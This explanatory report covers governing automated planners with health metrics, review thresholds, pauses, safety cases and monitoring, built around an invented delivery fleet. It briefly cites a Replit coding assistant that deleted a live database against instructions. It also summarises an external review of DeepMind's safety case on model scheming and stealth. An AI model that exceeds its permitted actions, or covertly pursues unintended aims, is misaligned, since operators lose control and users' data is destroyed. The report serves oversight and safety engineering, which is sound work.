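# Governing an AI planner with health metrics, review thresholds and pauses

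## What it means to govern a planner by health metrics

A *planner* is the automated component that chooses a larger system's next actions. It may be a search algorithm, a learned model or an agent built on a language model. Governing a planner by health metrics means writing down the conditions in which it is fit to work, agreeing on normal ranges in advance and measuring it at regular intervals. The operator also names the people or mechanisms that will examine the planner, limit it or take it out of service when a measurement leaves its range.

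Planners work at very different speeds. Many times a second, a driverless car's motion planner picks a path and speed for the next few seconds and passes them to the steering and brakes. A dispatch system, which assigns jobs to vehicles or crews and decides their order, has more time. A language-model agent, a language model connected to software tools, plans its own steps. When asked to fix a fault in a program, it decides which file to open, which command to run and when the work is done. Such an agent can do damage without moving anything physical. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

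All three planners take in orders, maps or sensor readings and produce plans, so an operator can count, time and test these inputs and outputs without understanding everything inside the planner. The main reason to treat a planner as a subsystem is that other components carry out its plans, so the operator can also narrow what it may decide, or replace it with a simpler method, without interrupting the vehicles, customers or staff.

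The boundary between the planner and its surroundings is partly artificial, though. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to a wrong action even though no single component seems to have failed. Measurements therefore have to cover the planner, its inputs and the people who act on its plans.

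A planner that scores well on tests still needs these measurements. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models on two sets of tasks, using twelve measures of reliability, such as whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task and whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose quickly but reliability improved only a little, so a more capable planner may still need as much monitoring as the one it replaces.

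### The delivery planner

The rest of this report uses one invented example, the delivery planner. It directs 200 driverless delivery vehicles and makes 10,000 plans a day, round the clock, or about seven a minute. A separate checker tests each plan before a vehicle carries it out, and normally rejects 20 a day. About 1 plan in 100,000 still sends a vehicle into a closed road, or 3 in 30 days. Five dispatchers answer requests for help, and each can handle 12 an hour. If the company switches the planner off, fixed routes carry 60% of the normal volume.

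These figures rule out two simple policies. The dispatchers cannot approve every plan, because the planner makes about 417 an hour and the five dispatchers can handle only 60 between them. The company also cannot switch the planner off at every doubt, because it loses 40% of its deliveries each time. It therefore needs some way to tell when the planner requires attention.

### One turn of the loop

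The loop starts with a *health metric*, a regularly measured quantity that shows whether the planner is working as assumed in its safety case. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use includes the *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions, such as places, weather and hours, in which the system is meant to work. A *monitor* is a mechanism separate from the planner that measures it and can raise an alert or trigger a response. The delivery company's *checker* is a monitor that tests each plan against fixed rules before anything moves, and the number of plans it rejects each day is a convenient health metric.

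The company then compares the metric with limits it set in advance. One is the *operating band*, the range within which the planner may run without special action. Another is the *review threshold*, a value at which a named person must examine the planner within a set time. If rejections normally sit near 20 a day and climb to 50 over a week, they are far outside any sensible operating band. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists what an operator should write down for each monitored condition: the assumption under watch, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response with its deadline, and the authority who confirms or resolves the event. Without the last two items, nobody is obliged to respond when a metric crosses its threshold.

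The reviewer finds that most of the rejected plans come from one district, where the city has reversed several one-way streets and the planner's map is out of date. The reviewer can now impose a *restriction*, which keeps the planner running but limits where, when, how much or with what authority it runs. Here, the restriction would keep it out of that district. If the bad plans had come from everywhere, the reviewer might have chosen a *pause*, which takes all decisions away from the planner until a stated condition for its return is met. The *fallback*, the simpler method or the people that take over, would then run the fleet, here on the fixed routes. Vehicles already on the road would need a *safe state*, a condition in which the whole system can wait without adding danger, known in driving rules as a minimal risk condition. Pan and colleagues propose a similar ladder for software agents,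 which starts with extra logging, moves to a halt and a request for human confirmation, and ends with blocking the action or isolating the system.

Then someone repairs the fault and the planner returns to use. The repair need not involve new code. Pan and colleagues also count retraining, a policy change and tighter permissions as repairs, and they point out that evidence from the old configuration may not hold for the new one. The company therefore retests whatever the new map affects and compares failure rates before and after the change.

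Rejections are useful in this story because they are a *leading metric*, one that moves before harm occurs. Closed-road entries are a *lagging metric* because they count harm that has already occurred. The company expects 0.7 of them in a week at the normal rate, so it would have learned almost nothing about the map from a week with none or one.

### Fast and slow loops

The delivery company runs two loops. The fast loop handles individual plans in milliseconds to minutes, usually without a person. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an example. At each step, the vehicle's planner proposes a command, and a monitor predicts the state of the vehicle and its mission over a fixed number of future steps. If any predicted state is unsafe or makes the mission impossible to complete, the monitor rejects the command and substitutes a cautious one, such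 as keeping to the lane and slowing down.

A fast loop can also restrict the planner for longer than one command. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has three modes: normal driving, degraded driving with lower speed limits, and an emergency stop in which the controller brakes, overriding the chosen path. Several checks monitor the car's estimate of its own position and motion. If they indicate different modes, the car uses the most cautious one.

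The hard part of governing a planner by health metrics is intervening fast enough. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that a monitor has to step in before the safety margin runs out, and that sensing, computing and applying the brakes all use up part of that margin.

The slow loop tracks trends over days and weeks and ends with a person making a decision. It is needed because a planner can get worse even while the fast loop works perfectly. On the day of the 50 rejections, no vehicle received any of the 50 bad plans, so each rejection, taken alone, was a success. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the same point about robots: repeated replanning, longer task times or a safety filter that cuts in more often can mean that margins are shrinking even when no single event counts as a failure. The checker also catches only the mistakes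 its rules cover. If a planner starts making more mistakes of other kinds, bad plans will increase but rejections will not, so the slow loop needs other metrics too.

An operator also finds out in the slow loop whether the safety case still holds. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026), on automated vehicles, reports a recommendation to attach *safety performance indicators* to the claims in a safety case. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, and if the metric crosses the threshold, the claim may be false. If the delivery company's safety case claims no more than 1 closed-road entry per 100,000 plans, the measured rate of these entries is the indicator for that claim.

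The slow loop is still an immature practice for AI systems. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on workshops where practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor systems in use.

### Where the method comes from

Factories have used the slow loop for a century. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched a control chart in a memorandum of 16 May 1924, according to NIST's online handbook, and published a book on the subject in 1931. A control chart plots one measurement of a process over time, with an upper and a lower limit. Shewhart saw that every process varies by chance, and that workers who adjust a machine after each bad part add to the variation. They should leave the machine alone while the points stay inside the limits and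 look for a specific cause when one falls outside.

Shewhart set the limits three standard deviations from the average, based on experience at Western Electric, the telephone system's manufacturer. At that width, a sound process gives a false alarm about once in 370 samples. Narrower limits sent people looking for causes that did not exist, and after enough false alarms they began to ignore the chart. Limits fixed in advance have since spread beyond factories. Nuclear plants use them to restrict operation, and stock exchanges use them to decide when to halt trading.

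The chart by itself does not settle who must act, or how soon. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, tried to build those rules into a management system. In 1971 the Chilean government of Salvador Allende, which was nationalising companies faster than it could learn to manage them, invited Beer to help, and the result was Project Cybersyn. Eden Medina describes the design in *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from a 2011 history. Telex machines would carry production figures from the factories to a single mainframe computer. Researchers would study each enterprise, choose the indicators to watch and set an acceptable range for each. A statistical program, Cyberstride, would then classify an odd figure as the start of a trend, a sudden lasting shift or a blip.

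Cybersyn is an ancestor of planner governance because of its rule for passing alerts upwards, which Medina describes in an earlier article. When an indicator left its range, at first only the manager of the affected enterprise would be told, and the manager would be free to fix the problem in any way. The team set a recovery time for each plant. If the problem wasn't fixed in that time, the alert went to an industry-wide committee inside CORFO, the state development agency, and then to higher levels if the committee also failed. Beer believed that a well-chosen recovery time would give each firm as much freedom as the whole system could tolerate.

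Very little of this ran as designed. According to Medina, the government regularly used only the telex network, which helped officials direct scarce trucks and fuel during a truck owners' strike in October 1972. Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972, but firms sent their data only once a day, and at one stage the mainframe took more than 48 hours to process it. The operations room, now famous from photographs, was a prototype that never went into operation. An economic simulator stayed experimental. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

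The recovery time fared worst. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that the results went straight to CORFO's control room without notice to the firms' managers. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), Cosma Shalizi's notes on Medina's book, cites a slightly different version, in which staff alerted the enterprise, the central telex room and the project's director at the same time. In both versions, the firm lost its chance to fix the problem before its superiors knew.

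*Networked Information and Industrial Output* (Edwards, 2026) tries to measure what Cybersyn achieved in the strike. It estimates that four priority sectors did better than a model predicted, by an average of 17 index points. Chance would produce a lead over other sectors as large as theirs about one time in ten. Food and beverages, where the need for coordination was greatest, gained no measurable protection. This is modest evidence that a communications network helps in an emergency, and it does not test Beer's alarm rule. Cybersyn is a precedent for the design of a slow loop, but it also shows two ways such a loop can fail. Data can arrive later than the trouble, and staff can skip the waiting period by telling everyone at once.

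### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever sets a band, a threshold or a deadline trades the risk of pausing a sound planner against the risk of running a faulty one. A needless pause cuts the delivery company's volume by 40% while it lasts and reduces the staff's trust in the next alarm. A missed fault can do more harm. Suppose a fault makes closed-road entries ten times as common, raising them to 1 plan in 10,000, or one vehicle a day. If the slow loop takes two weeks to detect the fault, 14 vehicles will have driven into closed roads, when the company would normally expect one or two.

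A tighter band catches faults sooner but stops a healthy planner more often. Better metrics can reduce both late detection and false alarms, but for any given metric the company has to trade one against the other. Pan and colleagues advise choosing the detection method based on the consequences of each error. Those consequences fall on different people at different times. A needless pause causes late parcels and complaints the same day, and everyone knows who ordered it. The harm from a faulty planner builds up slowly and falls partly on strangers in the street. A manager who has to set the threshold during a busy week will feel the effects of a pause far more than the harm from a fault, which is a strong reason to set it beforehand.

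## Define the planner's limits and write the safety case

A company can set thresholds before trouble starts only if it knows what they apply to. Twenty rejected plans a day is healthy for one version of the delivery planner, using a particular map on particular streets. After a software update or an extension to a new suburb, the same number may indicate a problem or may not. The company therefore starts by writing down what the planner is and where it may work. It then argues, with evidence, that the planner is safe enough to run within those limits.

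### Fix the boundary

The description of the delivery planner fits on one page.

| What to write down | Entry for the delivery planner |
|---|---|
| Software version | Release 4.2, with its settings and the trained model that predicts travel times |
| Inputs | Orders, the street map, the city's feed of road closures, vehicle positions and battery charge |
| Tools | A traffic service it can query and a booking system for charging points |
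| Authority | Assigns deliveries and chooses routes; cannot edit the map, change vehicle speeds or bypass the checker |
| Operational design domain | Twelve city districts, streets with limits up to 50 km/h, day and night, no snow or flooding |
| Who or what acts on the plans | The checker tests each plan, the vehicle's driving software carries it out, and a dispatcher steps in when a vehicle asks for help |

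The version matters because test results apply only to the software that was tested. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications run on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the configuration it tested. The operator of a planner built on such a model can at least record the supplier's name for the model, rerun a fixed set of test tasks every day, and treat an unexplained change in the results as a new version.

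The entry for authority should describe what the planner is able to do, which may be more than its instructions permit. The Replit coding assistant evidently had the access it needed to delete a live database, and it did so despite instructions not to.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN rules on automated driving, gives a usable list of what a manufacturer must describe in the operational design domain: geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users and traffic. The description is most useful if a machine can check it minute by minute. For example, a limit of "less than 5 millimetres of rain an hour at the nearest weather station" can trigger a restriction automatically, whereas "no heavy rain" leaves the decision to whoever is on shift.

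The company also records who or what acts on the plans, because a plan causes harm only when someone or something carries it out. Driving software that stops a vehicle at a barrier limits the damage from a bad route, but a technician who trusts the system and follows an outdated procedure provides no such protection.

Some systems have no separate planner. End-to-end driving systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from perception to decision, so the operator has to put the boundary around the whole model and list raw camera images among its inputs. Outsiders can see little of how the model decides and struggle to reproduce a mistake or find its cause. Japan raised concerns about these systems with the UN working group on automated driving in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

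### Look for unsafe commands

Once the limits are written down, the company can ask how a planner that stays within them might still hurt someone. One widely used method is *STPA*, or system-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA focuses on commands, whereas older methods such as fault tree analysis mostly trace accidents to failed parts. Commands matter because a planner can send a vehicle somewhere dangerous while every part works as designed.

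The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which are injury to people and damage to property, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is a vehicle on a closed road, where there may be an open trench or a crew at work. Next, they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of the commands and feedback between the parts of the system. The city publishes closures, the planner sends routes to the vehicles through the checker, and the vehicles report their positions. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to keep it in force for the wrong length of time.

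Suppose a burst water main closes Mill Street at 9:00, and the city lets delivery vehicles use a nearby bus lane as a detour until noon.

| How the command is unsafe | What happens |
|---|---|
| Given | At 9:20 the planner sends a vehicle down Mill Street |
| Withheld | A vehicle received its route through Mill Street at 8:55, and the planner never sends a new one |
| Mistimed | The planner sends a detour, but the vehicle has already passed the last turning before the closure |
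| Held too long | At 13:00 the planner is still sending vehicles down the bus lane |

A checker covers only part of this table. It can reject a new plan through Mill Street or the bus lane if its own closure data are current. But it has nothing to test when the planner sends no new route, and it will approve a detour that arrives late because the route is sound. The company therefore also has to measure what happens to vehicles already on the road.

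The last step is to ask why each unsafe command might occur. The planner might fail to send a new route because the closure feed is down, because it replans only when a new order arrives, or because the vehicle is in a tunnel without a signal. Each cause suggests a requirement. For example, the planner must reroute every affected vehicle as soon as it receives notice of a closure, and a vehicle that loses contact must stop at a barrier without waiting for instructions.

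The method also works for software agents, whose commands are calls to tools. A valid command to delete old files can still cause a loss if the agent sends it before the files are backed up.

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, and analysts can use it to find problems only with the commands on their diagram. If they forget that a dispatcher can also send a vehicle down a street, they will miss the accidents that a dispatcher's commands could cause.

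### Build the argument

Lee and colleagues define the three parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement about a particular thing that is either true or false. *Evidence* is an artefact, such as a test result or a log, that establishes facts people can trust. An *argument* is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and writers leave it out most easily. Suppose the delivery company claims that road closures reach the planner quickly, and its evidence is a log of 100 closures. The log supports the claim only if those closures resemble future ones. If all 100 came from planned roadworks on weekday mornings, they are weak evidence of how quickly a closure caused by a burst main on a Sunday night would reach the planner.

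Many engineers draw their safety cases in *goal structuring notation*, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes as a tree. The root is the main claim, or top goal. Strategies explain how each goal is divided into smaller ones, and evidence supports the goals at the bottom. Others use a notation named after claims, arguments and evidence, which holds much the same information but gives more room to the reasoning at each step. A small company can use a table or an indented list, as long as a reader can follow every claim down to its evidence.

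The delivery company's main claim might read: "Release 4.2 of the planner is safe enough to direct 200 vehicles within its operational design domain, with the checker and five dispatchers in place, until the next release or 30 June, whichever comes first." This specifies the version, the conditions, the safeguards and an expiry date. The company must also define "safe enough", perhaps as no more dangerous than the human-driven vans it replaced. Lee and colleagues warn that such comparisons are weaker than they look, because often nobody certified the older system as safe.

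The company then divides the main claim into six smaller ones, most of which come from the hazard analysis.

| Claim | Evidence at launch | Indicator that could show it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The planner sends vehicles only where and when the operational design domain allows | Simulated orders near the edges of the domain | Any vehicle outside the domain on a planned route |
| 2. At least 95% of road closures reach the planner within five minutes of publication | Log of 100 closures, 97 of them on time | Two or more late closures in any group of ten |
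| 3. After a closure, the planner reroutes every affected vehicle in time | Simulated closures at all hours | Any vehicle that passes the last turning without a new route |
| 4. The checker rejects every plan that breaks its rules | A set of deliberately faulty plans | Any faulty test plan that the checker approves |
| 5. No more than 1 plan in 100,000 sends a vehicle into a closed road | 3 entries in 300,000 plans over 30 days | More closed-road entries in 30 days than the agreed limit |
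| 6. The dispatchers can answer every request for help promptly | Request logs from a trial | More than 60 requests in any hour |

These claims are not equally strong. The evidence for claim 5 comes from real operation but covers only one month. If the city dug up few streets that month, the planner had few chances to fail, and the claim may not hold in the first busy summer. The simulations behind claim 3 can cover many more closures, but they assume simulated vehicles receive messages as reliably as real ones. The company therefore needs to record why it thinks each claim is true, as well as the numbers that support it.

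### Attach an indicator to each claim

The right-hand column of the table lists the safety performance indicators. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety performance indicator as "a metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim". To "condition" a claim means that the claim holds only while the metric stays on the right side of its threshold. Average delivery time is not a safety performance indicator, even if managers watch it closely, because no claim in the safety case depends on it.

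According to Ratiu and colleagues, at two Volkswagen companies and two German universities, UL 4600 requires operators to build these indicators into the safety case. Operators may not rely on lagging indicators alone. They must keep each indicator's data with the configuration that produced it and, whenever they update the software, consider whether the indicators need updating too. The standard strongly recommends comparing predictions from the leading metrics with later results from the lagging ones.

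By this definition, a crossed threshold means that the claim is false. But as Ratiu and colleagues stress, a claim can be false even when its indicator stays within the threshold. If a contractor digs up a street without telling the city, the closure feed shows no delay, but vehicles still drive into the hole. A crossed threshold is also harder to interpret when events are rare. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the company expects 3 closed-road entries in 30 days, but chance will produce 4 or more in about one month in three. If the company set its limit at 3, it would often conclude that a true claim was false.

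Engineers often attach indicators to a safety case without explaining why the indicators should keep anyone safe. Ratiu and colleagues wrote that explanation as an *argument pattern*, a template that others can fill in. Its top-level claim is that indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. To support this claim, an operator has to show that it has defined enough of the right indicators, collects and analyses violations in time, and responds adequately. Possible responses include lowering speeds, banning operation in certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. The operator may also have to repair the system or rewrite the safety case.

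They then test their own argument against eleven *challenge claims*. These include the possibilities that no set of indicators can cover an open world and that an early warning will still come too late for anyone to act. In response, they add a second layer of indicators to monitor the others. One of these detects losses that occurred without any warning from the indicators lower in the tree.

The delivery company can do this by hand. After each closed-road entry, someone checks whether the feed delay (claim 2) or the rerouting record (claim 3) had shown any warning sign. If three entries in a row had no warning sign, the company is probably measuring the wrong things.

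### Update the case from operating data

Engineers traditionally write a safety case before launch and revisit it at the next release. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a *dynamic safety case*, which operators keep updating with operating data, so that confidence in a claim rises or falls with the system's record. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) offers one way to calculate these changes in confidence.

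Their method uses *subjective logic*, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs. An opinion about a claim consists of belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s observations count against it, then:

b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is a constant, commonly 2, that sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. Uncertainty is about 0.02 after 97 successes in 100 trials and about 0.0002 after 9,700 in 10,000, although belief is nearly the same in both cases.

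While the system runs, the operator groups new observations into non-overlapping windows, computes an opinion for each window, and merges it with the existing opinion by *cumulative fusion*. When both opinions come from counts and use the same W, fusion adds the counts. If the window contains violations, a second operation moves some belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. Herd and Heinemann make this penalty proportional to the belief that the indicator failed. In the simplest version, the fraction of belief that moves equals the window's disbelief.

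For Claim 2 in the delivery company's safety case, for example, each window holds ten closures. A closure that arrives within five minutes supports the claim, and a late one counts against it. In the first window, all ten arrive on time. In the second, two are late, so its disbelief is 2 / (8 + 2 + 2), or one sixth.

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch: 97 on time, 3 late | 0.951 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
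| After the clean window: 107 on time, 3 late | 0.955 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| After adding the bad window's counts: 115 on time, 5 late | 0.943 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| After moving one sixth of belief to disbelief | 0.786 | 0.198 | 0.016 |

In a plain count, the two late closures would hardly have changed belief. The penalty gives them together the weight of 21 late closures, because Herd and Heinemann want a violation to have an immediate effect and a quiet period to restore confidence only gradually. In this example, the company would need 47 clean windows in a row, or 470 closures, to bring belief back to 0.955.

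The drawback is that the result depends heavily on the length of the window. Suppose that 100 closures come in after launch and only two are late, both among the last ten. Belief ends at about 0.80 with windows of ten, but at about 0.95 with a single window of 100. A manager who dislikes the lower number can therefore raise it by lengthening the window, so the company should fix the window length when it fixes the threshold.

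Herd and Heinemann tried the method on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before the simulated drives, the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of 0.956 and almost no uncertainty. They then added uncertainty by hand, because a large sample does not guarantee good data. During the drives, a video frame counted as a violation if the software missed at least half the cones within a set distance. When the software missed several cones, probably because some were hiding others, belief fell and then recovered slowly. A short night drive left considerable uncertainty because it supplied too few observations.

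The true position of every cone is known in a simulator, but rarely on a real road. For claim 2, the delivery company does have ground truth, because the city records when it publishes each closure. The method also assumes that windows are independent. An hour-long feed failure would break that assumption, because it could make every closure in several windows late for the same reason.

For a safety case with six claims, a simple rule such as "review the planner after two late closures in ten" probably works as well as the calculation and is easier to explain to the person on duty. The calculation is more useful in a large safety case, where dozens of uncertain claims support one main claim and nobody can combine them by eye. Even there, Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth.

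### Let outsiders attack the case

The people who write a safety case usually want to deploy the system it describes. They may have worked on it for years, and they know which conclusion their managers hope for. Critics can fairly ask whether the writers investigated the system's safety or only argued for deployment.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports what outside reviewers found in a safety case published by Google DeepMind. The case concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model fell short.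 Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, about four person-months in all, and published their findings in April 2026.

Many of the reviewers' objections concerned what the safety case covered. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. DeepMind did not say how long the case would remain valid, even though it relied on the absence of certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to improve.

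The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's reasoning that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that a model would therefore need exceptional stealth to do so. They cited two accidents. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Only the CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but neither accident required stealth. A faulty settings file could cause similar damage to the delivery fleet on a smaller scale, so the settings belong in the description of the version.

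The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities those tasks measure in real use.

In DeepMind's defence, the reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they held it to the stricter standard. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing material may exist unpublished. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

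Writers of a safety case can answer the charge of advocacy by deliberately searching for counter-arguments. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson in trying to show that the system was unsafe, because this counteracts writers' tendency to notice only what supports their case. They listed *defeaters*, specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail, and developed the strongest into *counter-cases*, full arguments for the opposite conclusion. The delivery company could ask an engineer from another team to write a counter-case. That engineer might begin with claim 5 and point out that the company knows only about the closed-road entries that vehicles or the public report. If half go unreported, the true rate is twice the claimed one.

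An employee who writes a counter-case still works for the company, so the other reply is independent review, whose value depends on access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports, in October 2025 and March 2026. Barrett and colleagues say that, unlike METR, they had only limited contact with the developer. As a result, they spent much of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind might have been able to give them, and four person-months of work allowed only one round of comments. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing system description before continuing. A company that wants a quick review should therefore send its description of the boundary first and let the reviewers question it before they read the rest.

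### What the UN rules require

Driverless vehicles will soon face mandatory review in many countries. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human.

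The manufacturer writes a safety case, which the British government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* describes as a structured case with claims, arguments and evidence. The draft rules contain few fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) quotes a meeting report in which Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's management system and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft.

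This leaves the manufacturer to argue how much testing is enough. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs, though Foretellix sells testing software and has an interest in strict requirements. The manufacturer must explain how it chose its test scenarios and which metrics and targets it used to decide that they cover the operational design domain reasonably well. The scenarios must include conditions at and beyond the domain's edges. Assessors consider simulation, track and road tests together, so good results in one can make up for gaps in another if the manufacturer can justify it.

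The rules also require a *safety management system*, the set of processes by which an organisation keeps its product safe. A safety case for release 4.2 does not show that the company will handle release 4.3 with the same care. According to Sidley, the management system must cover development, production, deployment and the period after deployment, with regular independent audits from inside and outside the company. One of the counter-cases against DeepMind was also that product tests are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind the product. At the delivery company, auditors would ask who may change the map, who approves a new release and who has to read the indicators each morning. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

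The rules come in two versions with different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the European Union, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide. The regulation binds countries that apply it, and an approval authority reviews the safety case. The parallel Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to adopt it. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations.

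Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice giving countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

The delivery company's planner may well fall outside these rules, because they cover the system that drives the vehicle and the planner only determines where the vehicle goes. The company would then need an approved driving system in each of its 200 vehicles but no approval for the software that directs them. Authorities are still working out how to judge a safety case even for driving systems. In a paper for the UN working group in autumn 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors,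 as well as some instructions that have no matching requirement.

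## Choose the health metrics

The delivery company's safety case has an indicator for each of its six claims, but some of those indicators change only after something has gone wrong on the road. To run the planner day to day, the company also needs metrics that change sooner. It can find them by asking, for each claim, what would happen first if the claim were false.

### From a claim to a metric

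Claim 3 is that the planner reroutes every affected vehicle in time after a closure. If this were false, a vehicle would pass the last turning before the closure without a new route. Before that happened, the time between a vehicle receiving its new route and reaching that turning would probably shrink, so a drop in this time is the earliest measurable sign.

The company then writes down what it will measure, in seconds. The denominator is the number of vehicles whose routes crossed a street that had just closed, because most of the 200 vehicles are nowhere near it. The data come from each vehicle's own record of its position and of when it received the route, since the planner's log shows only when the planner sent it. If the typical gap shrinks from 90 seconds to 40 over a month, claim 3 is still true, and the company has time to find out why the gap is shrinking.

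An early sign can also be wrong. In *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Selva Kumar (2024) derived indicators from the arguments of a safety case, then derived metrics from those indicators. Selva Kumar ran two driving systems side by side in six simulated towns and measured, among other things, how far their planned paths and their counts of nearby objects differed. The metrics detected hazards such as tailgating, but they also raised false alarms and missed some hazards. In one scene, the counts differed because one system included objects on the pavement. In another, both systems missed a bicycle, so comparing them could not reveal the error. The delivery company should therefore test each new metric on old records that contain known faults before relying on it.

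### Six families

Most useful metrics for a planner fall into six families.

| Family | Metric for the delivery planner | Denominator | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of inputs | Closures that reach the planner more than five minutes late | All closures the city publishes | City's publication times, planner's input log |
| Validity of plans | Plans the checker rejects, normally 20 a day | 10,000 plans a day | Checker's log |
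| Planning time | Seconds from order to finished plan, for the slowest 1% | All plans | Time stamps on orders and plans |
| Stability | Test orders for which a trivial change alters the plan | 200 stored orders, replanned every night | Test runs outside the live system |
| Fallback or human help | Requests to dispatchers | Hours that vehicles spend on the road | Dispatchers' request log |
| Outcomes | Vehicles that enter a closed road, normally 3 in 30 days | 100,000 plans | Vehicle positions, reports from the public |

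Input quality is the first thing to check when several metrics change at once, because a stale map can increase rejections, requests for help and closed-road entries together. For planning time, the slowest 1% is more informative than the average. That is 100 plans a day, and a plan that takes too long may be based on outdated vehicle positions.

The stability test changes an input that should not affect the route, such as the order of two parcels in a list. A different route is harmless if it is just as good, so the company should record both whether the route changed and how much longer the new one is. Along with the number of requests for help, it should record how long each vehicle waits for an answer. Above 60 requests an hour, the queue for the five dispatchers grows even if the planner gets no worse.

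### Why a planner needs leading and lagging metrics

The first five families mostly supply leading metrics, and outcomes supply the lagging ones. Leading metrics show problems sooner, partly because they count more common events. Suppose a fault doubles rejections from 20 to 40 a day and closed-road entries from 3 to 6 a month. If rejections were independent of one another, chance alone would produce 40 or more in a day about once in 50 years, so the company would notice the increase within a day. Chance alone produces 6 or more closed-road entries in about one month in twelve, so after a full month a manager could still reasonably attribute the increase to chance.

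Leading metrics cannot replace lagging ones, because a leading metric is only a guess about where harm will come from. Rejections, for example, also double if somebody adds a strict new rule to the checker. Hard braking is ambiguous too. San Francisco's transport agency supports counting it as a leading indicator of crashes, but points out that a sudden stop may be an excellent response to something nobody could foresee, or the result of careless driving a moment earlier (SFMTA, 2025). The company needs crash records to learn which kind of braking a fleet is doing. It therefore has to keep counting closed-road entries for months.

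### Measuring a language-model planner

A planner built on a language model needs closer attention to stability because it may produce different plans from identical inputs. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had lagged behind accuracy, and their study offers measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety that an operator can copy.

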